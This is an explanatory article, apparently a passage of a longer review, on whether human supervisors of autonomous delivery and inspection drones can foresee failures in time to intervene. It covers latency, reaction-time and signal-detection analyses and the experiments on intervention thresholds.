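# Human Supervision of Autonomous Drones: Can People Foresee Failures in Time to Intervene?

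## What a drone supervisor does and what counts as off-nominal behaviour

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft flown by software. Companies and public bodies use such drones to carry parcels and medical samples, inspect buildings and map wildfires. A supervisor on the ground watches the drone, can intervene, and usually remains responsible for the flight. In US aviation, the supervisor is often the pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight's safety. Operators and regulators rely on the supervisor to step in when something goes wrong, but this works only if the supervisor learns of the problem while intervention can still help. For fast failures, the supervisor has to foresee the problem.

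The drone supervisor's job grew out of piloting. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) reports interviews with 27 experts on unmanned vehicles about the US Department of Defense's plan at the time to move from crews who operate one vehicle to single supervisors who manage several. The paper concentrates on monitoring and problem detection, which earlier research had ranked as the most complex part of supervision, and concludes that the displays then in use did not meet operators' needs. The interviews did not test anyone's ability to notice or foresee a failure. The change has since reached civilian aviation. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, a proposed US rule would require drone companies to employ operations supervisors for overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights.

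### One delivery flight

UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, described its planned flights near The Villages, Florida, to the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The details here are the company's account, as reproduced in the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), not the regulator's findings. The supervisor sits in Kentucky, and the aircraft is a Matternet M2, a small four-rotor drone.

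Most of the decisions come before take-off. UPS planners choose a route that keeps the risks on the ground and in the air acceptable, and load it with a geofence, a virtual boundary around the route. The flight crew cannot change the route. A ground worker inspects the aircraft. The drone flies at about 275 feet (84 metres). Its autopilot navigates with two GPS receivers while a fault-management program checks whether the drone can stay within safe flight limits. If the drone can't, or if it crosses the geofence, a parachute opens automatically on its own battery power. If a failure of the main flight computer cuts the control link for longer than a set time, the drone flies to the nearest safety zone and lands.

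The supervisor learns about other traffic mainly from a radar display. A crewed aircraft first appears as a blue symbol, which turns white when the software projects that the aircraft will enter the zone where alerts sound. Inside that zone, the symbol is yellow, with a spoken "caution", as long as the software projects that the two aircraft will stay "well clear" of each other, which UPS defines as 250 feet apart vertically or 2,000 feet horizontally. If the software projects that they will not stay well clear, the symbol turns red and the supervisor hears "warning". The supervisor may act at any time, and must act when the symbol turns red, using one of four commands: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land.

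At Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, the software handles more of the work. Blanks, writing for the company in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, explains that the navigation system plans each route and that the system also runs its own health checks and responds to contingencies. Supervisors have no camera feed or joystick. Gizmodo reports that they follow the drones' GPS positions on a map and keep track of weather and air traffic. In a company video, one supervisor called the aircraft "very good at monitoring themselves". Wing lists one pilot for every 32 aircraft. It gives a cruising speed of 104 km/h and a delivery range of 10 km, so the longest outbound leg takes about six minutes at cruise.

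A Wing supervisor's least targeted command is pause, which stops further drones from departing. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the command in a simulator study that Oregon State University ran with the company. A pause limits how many aircraft a problem can reach, but it does little for a drone already in trouble. For that drone, the supervisor needs a command such as Emergency Land, or a takeover, which transfers control from the automation to the person. Neither UPS nor Wing describes a takeover in which a person steers the aircraft by hand. Inspection work can differ. *FleetScape* (2026) presents a mixed-reality display that lets a supervisor switch between watching a fleet and flying one of its drones. Six experienced pilots tried it on simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. The display helped them follow the situation and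 see which control mode was active, though their awareness reached a limit as the fleet grew. The trial was not designed to test whether they could foresee a failure.

### Who controls what, and what the supervisor knows

Under supervisory control, a computer makes the moment-to-moment corrections to a drone's path that a person would make under manual control. The person sets goals, watches the results and intervenes occasionally. The division of work between them varies. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025), a study of medical drone flights in upstate New York, uses a five-level scale on which higher levels require less of the person at every phase of flight. At the upper end, the drone keeps its distance from other aircraft and carries out its own contingency plans.

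A supervisor is "in the loop" for an action if the system needs their approval before acting, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless they stop it. (In "human-in-the-loop simulation", the phrase means only that real people take part.) The UPS supervisor is on the loop, because the drone continues along its route unless a command arrives. In the company's account, though, the supervisor also makes the manoeuvre that avoids a crewed aircraft, so a supervisor who misses the red symbol has failed at their own task rather than just failed to catch someone else's mistake.

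A supervisor's knowledge of the flight is called situation awareness, and it has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening, for instance that a new symbol has appeared on the radar. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the symbol is a helicopter whose path crosses the drone's. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, here that the two will pass too close unless one of them turns. Foreseeing a failure is a level 3 task. The UPS display does some of the projection for the supervisor because its colours already include a forecast, so a supervisor who waits for red is reacting to the software's projection rather than making one.

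Adams and colleagues show how hard level 3 is to measure. During simulated shifts, they asked six Wing pilots, "Do you expect to change the system status in the next three minutes?" The correct answer was nearly always "no". A pilot could score well by always expecting no change, so the score is weak evidence of whether that pilot would have foreseen a real one.

### Off-nominal behaviour and its neighbours

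Engineers call a flight nominal when it goes as planned. Off-nominal behaviour is anything outside what the system was designed or expected to do in the present conditions, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a two-minute hover is nominal if the supervisor has pressed Hold, but off-nominal if nothing in the drone's instructions or surroundings calls for it.

Off-nominal behaviour is distinct from a fault, an anomaly or an emergency. A fault is a defect in a part or in the software that can cause off-nominal behaviour, though it may stay hidden for many flights. An anomaly is a departure from the usual pattern in the data, and it can turn out to be sensor noise. An emergency is a situation that threatens harm soon and requires immediate action, whatever its cause. Disturbances that the drone handles itself are also not off-nominal. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways and the controller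 tilts it into the wind to keep it on its route, its behaviour is nominal, even if the tilt looks alarming. The behaviour becomes off-nominal when the wind exceeds what the controller can correct and the drone drifts off its route.

### Four test cases

A stopped motor is a fault, but it does not always make the aircraft's behaviour off-nominal. Wing builds its drones with several motors, batteries and navigation systems, and a drone with enough spare capacity may continue along its route much as before. A four-rotor drone such as the M2 has less spare capacity. If it can no longer stay within safe limits, its behaviour is off-nominal and, according to UPS, its parachute opens without anyone's permission. The supervisor then has to recover the drone.

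A drone that takes an odd but safe detour is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what "expected" means. On the UPS system the route is fixed, so any unplanned departure from it is off-nominal. Wing's software plans its own routes, so a strange loop on the map might be a sensible response to something the supervisor cannot see, which is nominal, or a harmless planning error, which is off-nominal. The two can look the same on the screen. "Expected" is best read as what the designers specified for those conditions, rather than what a particular supervisor foresaw. Otherwise every surprise would count as a failure, and a supervisor who knew the system badly would appear to find more failures than one who knew it well.

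The third drone follows a wrong altitude reading. If the reading is 100 feet too high, the autopilot holds the drone at an indicated 275 feet when it is really at 175, closer to trees and cables than intended. This is plainly off-nominal, but the drone's own data contain no anomaly because the reading is steady and matches the plan. A display fed by the same sensor repeats the error, and a second sensor exposes it only if the two sensors disagree. The error doesn't become an emergency until the drone nears an obstacle, and by then there may be little time to intervene.

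People also tend to accept what automation reports, a habit researchers call automation bias. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) comes close to the altitude case because it examined how an operator perceives the situation when a drone supplies incorrect information. Participants watched videos of drone missions and answered questions about them. Most were online workers with no drone expertise, but seven had flown autonomous aircraft. A questionnaire after a video can show whether a viewer noticed and understood an error, but not whether they would have foreseen it or intervened in time.

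In the last case, a crewed aircraft enters the area. The drone has no fault and is doing what its designers intended, so its behaviour is nominal, although the situation may become an emergency within a minute. Its behaviour becomes off-nominal only if it should give way and doesn't. Whether it should give way depends partly on the law. The proposed US rule, whose final version is due by 7 December 2026 according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. Under that rule, a drone that held its course towards such an aircraft could be behaving as designed. Experiments often use crewed aircraft as their unexpected event, as Adams and colleagues did, but a pilot who handles one well has shown skill at watching traffic, which is weak evidence of an ability to foresee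 a failure of the drone.

### Failures that give warning and failures that give none

A supervisor can foresee some failures by following a trend, such as a battery draining faster than it should or visibility falling gradually. Other failures come without warning. The NASA study *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes "brittle failures", in which automation meets conditions outside its design envelope, the range it was built to handle, and passes suddenly from normal operation to failure. The person who must then put things right has often lost track of the situation, because the automation had been doing the work.

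Their own experiment used problems that developed gradually. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones over a wildfire. In one scenario, a single drone's battery drained abnormally fast, and in the other, worsening weather affected all four drones. The pilots could send drones back to base, reassign a route or order an emergency landing. In half of the trials, a software assistant showed a risk score and how it had changed over the past four minutes, and recommended a command once the score reached 50 out of 100. In the other half, the pilots had to recognise the problem unaided. The assistant made no significant difference to performance, but this was an exploratory study of ten people, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant helps.

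The researchers started timing when the event began, for example when visibility fell below the legal minimum for visual flight, and recorded when the pilot previewed and executed a command. They therefore measured how fast pilots detected a problem and chose a response. A pilot who had foreseen the loss of visibility would have acted before the timing started.

A warning sign also has to reach the supervisor. A worn motor may draw more current for several flights before it stops, but a supervisor whose screen shows only positions on a map cannot see this, even though it is in the drone's own data. Supervisors can also miss a sign that is on the screen. In the Oregon State trials, the weather display was a coded line of text, and in one version the wind figure changed from 12 to 22 knots to signal approaching high winds. Adams and colleagues found that pilots often took some time to notice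 the update, and that a few had still not paused operations minutes later, probably because they had missed it.

For each kind of failure, the question is whether a person could have foreseen it, and from what evidence. Evidence of the crewed aircraft is usually available, because radar or the aircraft's own broadcasts reveal its approach well before it is close. A motor's current or vibration may give warning that it will fail, but there is no warning if a bird strikes it. A supervisor might foresee the detour if they knew how the route planner works and saw the storm it will avoid. The wrong altitude reading is the hardest of the four to notice, because every figure the drone sends looks normal. To suspect it, the supervisor would need an independent view of the drone, such as one from a camera, a ground radar or a colleague near the route.

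## Anticipating, detecting and reacting: how much time a supervisor has

Good evidence on the screen helps a supervisor only if they can act on it in time, which depends on three abilities. Anticipation is judging that a failure is coming before it has begun or before any alarm has sounded. Detection is noticing abnormal behaviour already under way. Reaction is choosing and carrying out a response once the supervisor knows about the problem.

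If a drone's battery is draining too fast, a supervisor can anticipate the failure by comparing the remaining charge with the distance home and recalling the drone while it is still flying normally. A supervisor who notices the problem only when the drone starts to sink has detected the failure. Reaction is how quickly that person then picks a landing site and how good the site is.

Anticipation, detection and reaction need separate tests. A test of anticipation must record a judgement or an action before the trouble begins. It must also include flights on which nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a person who always predicts failure gets a perfect score. A test of detection must leave out the alarm, or it mostly measures whether people hear alarms. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025), twenty students watched a simplified control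 task in which software normally corrected abnormal lights and dials. When the software stopped working, they had ten seconds to correct each one themselves. This tested detection and reaction, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone anticipated the software's failure.

A supervisor who is good at anticipating problems may not be good at detecting them or reacting to them. Someone who plans well around the weather may still miss a red symbol on the radar display, and a quick reaction can be a poor one. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* examined drivers who had to take control from an automated car and avoid an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted sooner, but they handled the car more roughly and took over less well. The paper attributes this to their having no time to take in the traffic around them. The experiment did not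 test anticipation, so it can't show how closely a person's ability to anticipate is related to how quickly they react.

### The time condition

Between the first usable sign of trouble and the harm itself, the supervisor has to notice the sign, understand it and decide what to do. The command then has to reach the drone, and the drone has to recover by stopping, turning or landing. The lead time is the interval between the first usable sign and the last moment at which an intervention still works. An intervention works only if the drone has room left to recover, so the recovery determines when the lead time ends. Everything before the recovery has to fit inside it:

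noticing + understanding + deciding + link delay ≤ lead time

When a supervisor relies on a picture or reading from the drone, the link delay includes both the time for that information to come down and the time for the command to go up.

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a crane that its sensors have missed, and it can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 m. If the supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, and the communication link adds 0.5 seconds, the drone travels 52.5 m before it starts braking. A sign of the problem must therefore appear when the drone is at least 75 m from the crane.

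If the sign appears at 60 m instead, the lead time is only (60 − 22.5) ÷ 15 = 2.5 seconds, and the command comes 1 second too late. The drone starts braking 7.5 m from the crane and hits it at about 12 m/s, having lost less than a fifth of its speed. At 30 m/s, the drone travels twice as far during the delay and four times as far while braking, so the sign would have to appear 195 m away.

Worsening weather usually allows far more time. Suppose visibility is 8 km and falls by 200 m a minute, so that it reaches a limit of 5 km in 15 minutes. If the drone needs 6 minutes to fly home, the supervisor has a lead time of 9 minutes, and a few seconds of link delay or hesitation hardly matter. The difficulty is noticing the change, just as some of the Oregon State pilots were slow to notice the wind update.

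### How long the link and the supervisor take

Half a second is a cautious assumption for a good mobile connection. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone using a commercial 5G network in Türkiye. A command and its acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds on average, and 95% of the measurements were at or below 150 milliseconds. Video took 77.5 milliseconds. Even counting the whole average round trip as command delay, the total would be under 0.2 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 m/s would travel less than 3 m. But the drone stayed within a range of 100 m and flew no higher than about 25 m, and a drone's mobile connection can get worse as it climbs. In *Towards enabling reliable immersive teleoperation through Digital Twin* (2023), data throughput fell from about 60 to 10 megabits per second above 20 m because the drone was in direct view of neighbouring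 base stations whose signals interfered. The average command delay in that study was 146 milliseconds.

Much of the delay arises outside the network. In *AirSwarm* (2025), a small drone hovered 10 m from its controller on local Wi-Fi. Commands took about 26 milliseconds, but video took 175, mainly because of compression and limited Wi-Fi bandwidth. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured the full delay for a remotely driven car, from the remote steering wheel to the car's own wheel and from the car's camera back to the screen. Of a total of about 500 milliseconds, they attributed roughly 270 to the car's steering mechanism, 120 to the camera and only about 25 to the network. The car was parked throughout, and a drone's motors may respond differently from a steering column, but the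 result suggests that network figures alone understate the delay.

Delay can also rise suddenly. In *A Vision of XR-aided Teleoperation System Towards 5G/B5G* (2020), control delay rose to about 1.3 seconds when the researchers sent commands 60 times a second and a buffer overflowed. At 15 m/s, a drone flies about 20 m in that time, almost the whole stopping distance in the example. Delayed video can mislead supervisors as well as slow them down. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* describes a remote operator for the robotaxi company Waymo who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red.

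The figure of three seconds for the supervisor is much less certain. It is close to the average for drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking was 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, the times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than average, so planning for the mean leaves slower drivers too little time. The drivers were also responding to a request to act, so a drone supervisor who has to notice the trouble unaided is at a disadvantage.

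Drone pilots took longer in NASA's simulations. *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear* (Santiago and Mueller, 2015) tested 21 professional pilots flying a large simulated drone past other aircraft. In the first of two experiments, pilots took a median of 16 seconds after an alert to send an avoiding manoeuvre, or 27 seconds when they first obtained clearance from air traffic control. In the second, which used a better display and improved training, the medians were 9 and 16 seconds. These times cover only encounters that pilots resolved successfully, so they exclude any slow responses that ended in failure.

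In the braking example, the sign would have to appear 165 m from the crane if the supervisor took 9 seconds, and 270 m away if the supervisor took 16. These distances are not predictions for a delivery drone, because the NASA pilots had to work out a new heading or altitude and enter it, whereas a UPS supervisor can choose Hold. The pilots also often had time to spare, and people tend to use the time available. Liang and colleagues, for example, report that drivers generally take longer when the car gives them more time. Still, three seconds looks optimistic unless the supervisor is already watching that drone and has a simple command ready.

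In the same simulations, pilots often failed to keep their distance from other aircraft when they had little warning. They were supposed to stay "well clear", by a much larger margin than the one UPS uses. In 18 encounters in the first experiment, they had less than 20 seconds of warning before they would lose that margin, and they lost it in 16. In the second experiment, with warnings of up to 20 seconds, they kept the margin in 76% of encounters with aircraft that only the drone's radar could detect, and in 50% of those with aircraft that broadcast their position. With more than 20 seconds, they kept it in 96% and 93%, respectively. Their faster responses in the second experiment may explain why they did better on short warnings, but the display and the training had changed too.

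All of this measures responses to alerts, but one finding comes closer to measuring anticipation. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues analysed 12 pilots' responses in the first experiment step by step. On average, the pilots began entering a manoeuvre 19 seconds after the alert, but they began 7% of manoeuvres before the yellow or red alert appeared. They may have foreseen those conflicts, though a white symbol could already have marked the other aircraft as one to watch. Any conflicts they foresaw were with traffic and did not involve a failure of their own drone.

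Fern and colleagues also found that displays that recommended a manoeuvre and let pilots try out alternatives cut the time spent entering a response from 22 seconds to 13, but made no significant difference to how soon pilots began. Pilots sent the final manoeuvre to the drone after an average of 34 seconds with those displays and 42 with basic ones. (The paper also gives this difference as about 14 seconds, which does not match the averages.) These times are longer than Santiago and Mueller's medians partly because they include the time up to the last correction a pilot sent rather than the first.

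### Hits, misses and false alarms

A supervisor who has enough time still has to judge whether a sign means trouble. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, gives separate measures of how well a person can tell failing drones from healthy ones and how ready they are to act, which a simple score combines.

A supervisor's decision has four possible outcomes. Intervening on a failing drone is a hit, and leaving it alone is a miss. Intervening on a healthy drone is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of failing flights on which the supervisor intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for healthy flights. A supervisor who intervenes on every flight has a hit rate of 100% but can't tell failing flights from healthy ones.

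Sensitivity is the ability to tell failing flights from healthy ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from each kind of flight follows a bell curve, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give d′ = 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before acting. For a drone supervisor, it corresponds to the intervention threshold, the level of perceived risk at which they intervene. Lowering it increases both hits and false alarms. Only better sensitivity, from clearer displays or more knowledge of the drone, can raise the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate.

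Even a sensitive supervisor will mostly intervene on healthy drones if failures are rare. Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 fails. Over 100,000 flights, a supervisor with a 90% hit rate catches 90 of the 100 failures. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the supervisor also intervenes on 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy flights. Of the 5,085 interventions, 90 are needed, which is under 2%. The table shows how these results change if the same supervisor becomes more or less willing to intervene while sensitivity stays the same.

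| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Failures missed, of 100 | Unneeded interventions | Share of interventions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 19% | 2 | about 19,100 | 0.5% |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Strict | 73% | 1% | 27 | 999 | 6.8% |

If a supervisor catches 90% of failures, half of the interventions will be needed only if false alarms occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 healthy flights. The same calculation applies to warning software. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures at a robot's stove task, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. It also raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful attempts. Eight attempts are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but a false alarm on one in eight healthy flights would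 make more than 99% of warnings false if failures were as rare as in the example.

A low share of needed interventions can be acceptable if a missed failure does much more harm than an unneeded intervention. In the example, the supervisor makes about 55 unneeded interventions for every failure caught. That is worthwhile if a crash does as much harm as 100 unneeded landings, but not if it does only as much as 50. This comparison assumes that every hit prevents a crash. In signal detection theory, however, a correct judgement counts as a hit even if it comes a second too late to keep the drone from hitting the crane.

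### Why acting earlier usually means more false alarms

Waiting gives a supervisor more evidence. When a drone has drifted sideways for one second, the cause could be a gust that the controller is about to correct. If the drift lasts several seconds, a fault becomes more likely. If each second brings an independent reading of equal quality, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of readings. If one reading gives d′ = 1, a supervisor who wants to catch 90% of failures after one second has to accept false alarms on 61% of healthy flights. That figure falls to 24% after four seconds and 4% after nine. But at 15 m/s, the drone travels 120 m between the first second and the ninth. Real readings are not independent, so waiting helps less than in this example, though it helps more when a fault grows worse and becomes easier to recognise.

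Forecasts have the same problem, because more can change before they come true. Fern and colleagues used a wider safety margin for the early yellow alert than for the later red one, so some yellow alerts never turned into red ones even when the pilot did nothing. According to a NASA white paper, wider and earlier alert thresholds may help pilots stay clear of other aircraft, but they can also lead to more manoeuvres, including unnecessary ones.

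Early signs of failure are usually weak, so the supervisor has to choose between acting on them and waiting. An exception is when a drone has too little charge to reach any landing site, which is both an early and a nearly conclusive sign. People differ in how long they wait. In a robot experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), novices stepped in earlier than experienced users, who gave the robot time to recover.

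An unneeded intervention can also cause problems. Hold uses up battery charge, and an emergency landing can strand a medical sample or put the drone down somewhere unsuitable. Turning away from one aircraft can take the drone towards another, and Santiago and Mueller note that a manoeuvre without clearance can disrupt a controller's plan and contribute to further conflicts. In a similar case from medicine, *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) tested a failure predictor for a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. The predictor caught at least 99% of failures in simulation, but on a physical test bench it often gave warnings during runs that were going well. In a patient, such warnings could lead an operator to withdraw the wire unnecessarily.

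Early requests can also make later ones less effective. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. They say takeovers improve when drivers get more time than they are likely to need, but get worse when the extra time is excessive.

An intervention can even spoil a task that would have succeeded. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model rather than a person supervised a robot. With the supervisor, the robot completed 37 of the 85 tasks it had failed alone, but it failed 11 that it had previously completed. The supervisor had intervened in all 11, though some might have failed on a second attempt even without intervention. Once, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

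## Experiments on when supervisors decide to intervene

No published experiment appears to have asked people supervising an autonomous drone to predict off-nominal behaviour before anything went wrong, so there are no hit rates, false-alarm rates or lead times for their anticipation. Wing's pilots answered a similar question about the next three minutes, but the right answer was nearly always "no". Most other experiments record when people step in, which response they choose, or how well they cope after the automation fails. A few include parts of a test of anticipation.

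### Predictions made before the event

The closest set-up comes from research on weightlessness. In *Microgravity induces overconfidence in perceptual decision-making*, 22 people watched short videos from the camera of a drone flying through a cave. The drone followed one of 21 paths, about half of which led out of the cave and the rest into its walls. The steepest safe path had a pitch of 7.83 degrees and the shallowest fatal one 9.79 degrees, so safe and fatal paths differed by less than two degrees in the hardest cases. Predicting where the path will end from such a video is projection, the third level of situation awareness.

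In the cave task, the angle of the path determined the outcome, and viewers could see that angle. A drone supervisor has to judge whether software that is flying well now will soon stop doing so, often from much less direct signs. Crashes in the cave were also about as common as safe exits, whereas a delivery supervisor may watch thousands of flights without a crash. The experimenters meant the ground test mainly as preparation and a baseline for a second test, on an aircraft whose dives produce brief weightlessness. The overconfidence mentioned in the paper's title was found in that second test, which had only two participants.

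*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) asked participants to bet on whether a robot would succeed at a task before they watched a video of the attempt. Each time they bet on success and the robot failed, their payout fell by $2. They saw a description of the task and a photo of the workspace before betting, so they could judge only from how hard the task looked and how the robot had done in earlier videos. This is closer to deciding before take-off whether a drone should fly than to noticing mid-flight that something is going wrong.

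A direct test could combine the cave videos with the bets. Viewers would watch drone flights, some of which later fail, and the video would stop at a set time before the fault begins. If, ten seconds before the fault, viewers predicted failure in 28 of 40 failing flights and in 8 of 40 healthy ones, their hit rate would be 70% and their false-alarm rate 20%, well above guessing. Stopping other videos five and twenty seconds before the fault would show how early viewers can foresee a failure, and the experimenters could compare that with the time the drone needs to recover.

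The method for stopping the video already exists. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, the study of students whose software stopped correcting lights and dials, used a standard technique in which the researcher freezes the task without notice, blanks the screen and asks questions. The questions were about the current state of the task. Asking what would happen next during the same pause would have tested projection.

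Other drone experiments came close to measuring anticipation but gave participants a different task. *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making* describes a simulated radar display with a drone at its centre and traffic moving down towards it. An avoidance system chose to pass the traffic on the left or the right, and was wrong a quarter of the time. In each trial, participants had 6.6 seconds to pick a side themselves before they saw the system's choice. Someone who has already worked out the right answer is well placed to notice a wrong one. But the experiment measured which way participants thought the drone should turn, not whether they expected its system to make a mistake.

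In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, participants monitored a drone's autopilot that sometimes steered around one obstacle and into the path of another. An orange circle warned them when the drone came too close. A watchful participant might have seen the second obstacle before the warning appeared, but participants were instructed to order an emergency descent when they detected the warning. The experiment therefore measured how they detected and reacted to the warning, not whether they could foresee a collision.

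*Give Me a Choice* (2024) gave participants even less to notice. They watched ten 40-second videos of simulated autonomous drones, and near the end of each one, a sound and highlighted icons alerted them to a critical situation. They then had up to seven seconds to weigh the sensor readings, check the video for somewhere to land, and choose an action. Responding to an alarm is a realistic part of a supervisor's job, but the task didn't test whether participants could detect the problem themselves.

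### The intervention threshold

Without an alarm, a supervisor must judge when a problem is serious enough to act on. *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) studied that decision using a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects real equipment to a simulation. Participants watched an autonomous system while the experimenters disturbed it by controlled amounts, and they could trigger an emergency landing. Disturbance intensity significantly affected whether people intervened, but reaction times did not differ notably.

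The study concludes that people were judging the state of the system and that their sense of risk played a decisive part, with an implicit intervention threshold. A simple model shows how such a threshold could produce the result. Suppose a supervisor judges risk by how far the drone tilts, with a threshold of 15 degrees, and suppose that the judgement varies from one occasion to the next by a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The chance of intervening is then

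P(intervene) = Φ((tilt − 15) ÷ 5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The supervisor lands the drone 16% of the time at a tilt of 10 degrees, 50% at 15 degrees and 84% at 20 degrees. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Another supervisor with a threshold of 20 degrees would land the drone only half the time at the strongest of these tilts, although both see exactly the same flight.

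In this model, the supervisor responds only to a tilt that is already visible, and stronger tilts produce more landings. The main result of the disturbance study, which measured decisions to intervene in trouble already under way, therefore fits a response to visible instability at least as well as it fits foresight.

Foresight would produce a different pattern. Suppose the drone's tilt grows by 2 degrees a second and the drone becomes unrecoverable at 20 degrees. A supervisor who waits until the tilt reaches 15 degrees has 2.5 seconds left, while one who notices the growth and intervenes at 8 degrees has 6 seconds. A steady tilt of 8 degrees would be harmless, so the earlier intervention is a response to the growth. To distinguish these two strategies, an experimenter would compare how often supervisors intervene on steady and growing disturbances when the two look equally strong. Supervisors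 who project the trend should intervene more often on the growing one.

The similar reaction times are harder to interpret. Stronger disturbances should have produced faster responses if they built up gradually, because they would have reached people's thresholds sooner, but there is less reason to expect a difference if each began at full strength. Reaction times could also be measured only for people who intervened. Those who landed the drone during a weak disturbance may have been the most easily alarmed participants, and so perhaps the quickest to react. This could hide a real effect of intensity on reaction time.

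The study's findings on decisions and reaction times do not show how many of those landings were hits, where the drone would otherwise have failed, and how many were false alarms. A drone's controller may still be able to correct bad shaking, and once the drone has landed nobody can see what it would have done. Finding out would require repeating the same disturbance without anyone intervening.

### What moves the threshold

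A supervisor's threshold also depends on what the automation has done before. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people use a collision-avoidance aid while monitoring drones. The aid was prone to false alarms in some conditions and to misses in others. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, because in earlier work false alarms might have had more effect simply by being more conspicuous.

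The researchers measured compliance, which is agreeing with the aid when it raises an alarm, and reliance, which is agreeing with it when it stays silent. Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, explains the difference using a smoke detector in the presentation *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. Leaving the building when the detector sounds is compliance, and staying inside when it doesn't is reliance. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both.

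So false alarms make people slower to believe an alarm, and misses make them less willing to assume that silence means all is well. The second effect could help supervisors, because someone who has seen the aid miss a conflict has reason to act on their own reading of the traffic. But both measures record whether people choose to agree with the aid, and a person can disagree with a silent aid without having foreseen a conflict.

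Distrust can also spread from one drone to another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. They trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. Supervisors may therefore have a lower threshold for intervening on a healthy drone when another drone is unreliable. If so, the extra interventions would add false alarms without any new sign of danger from the healthy drone.

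The automation in these experiments made errors far more often than a delivery company could accept. Yamani describes the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments as unrealistically high, and outlines a new experiment on whether people remain ready to intervene when the automation is highly reliable. The autopilot in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* made an error in 40% of trials in one condition and 7% in the other.

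The failure rate affects the threshold for intervening even if supervisors stay fully attentive, because a faint sign of trouble is less worth acting on when failures are rare. Take a supervisor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, for whom a missed failure is as bad as 100 unneeded interventions. Using the threshold that leads to the least total harm, the supervisor catches over 99% of failures if 40% of flights fail, but only 44% if one flight in 1,000 does. An intervention rate measured in the laboratory therefore can't be applied to routine flights, even for the same person and display.

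### Who steps in early, and whether it helps

The novices who intervened early in the robot experiment by Jiang and colleagues may have foreseen trouble, or they may have been quicker to mistake a delay for a failure. The experiment's design helps somewhat to tell which. The robot was a simulated tracked ground vehicle exploring tunnels, not a drone, and a stuck ground robot can sit still while its supervisor thinks. The 27 participants, recruited from staff and PhD students at two Australian research institutions, each supervised the robot on four maps. They watched a 3D map, the planned route and the robot's camera feeds, and could help once per map by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

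The designers gave each map a point where the robot would get stuck or, in one case, choose an inefficient route. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a baseline, the moment the robot had been stuck at the failure point for ten seconds. The simulation stopped after the person placed a waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored as a result. The confidence ratings in the table, on a scale from 1 to 10, come from the 19 people who gave complete answers.

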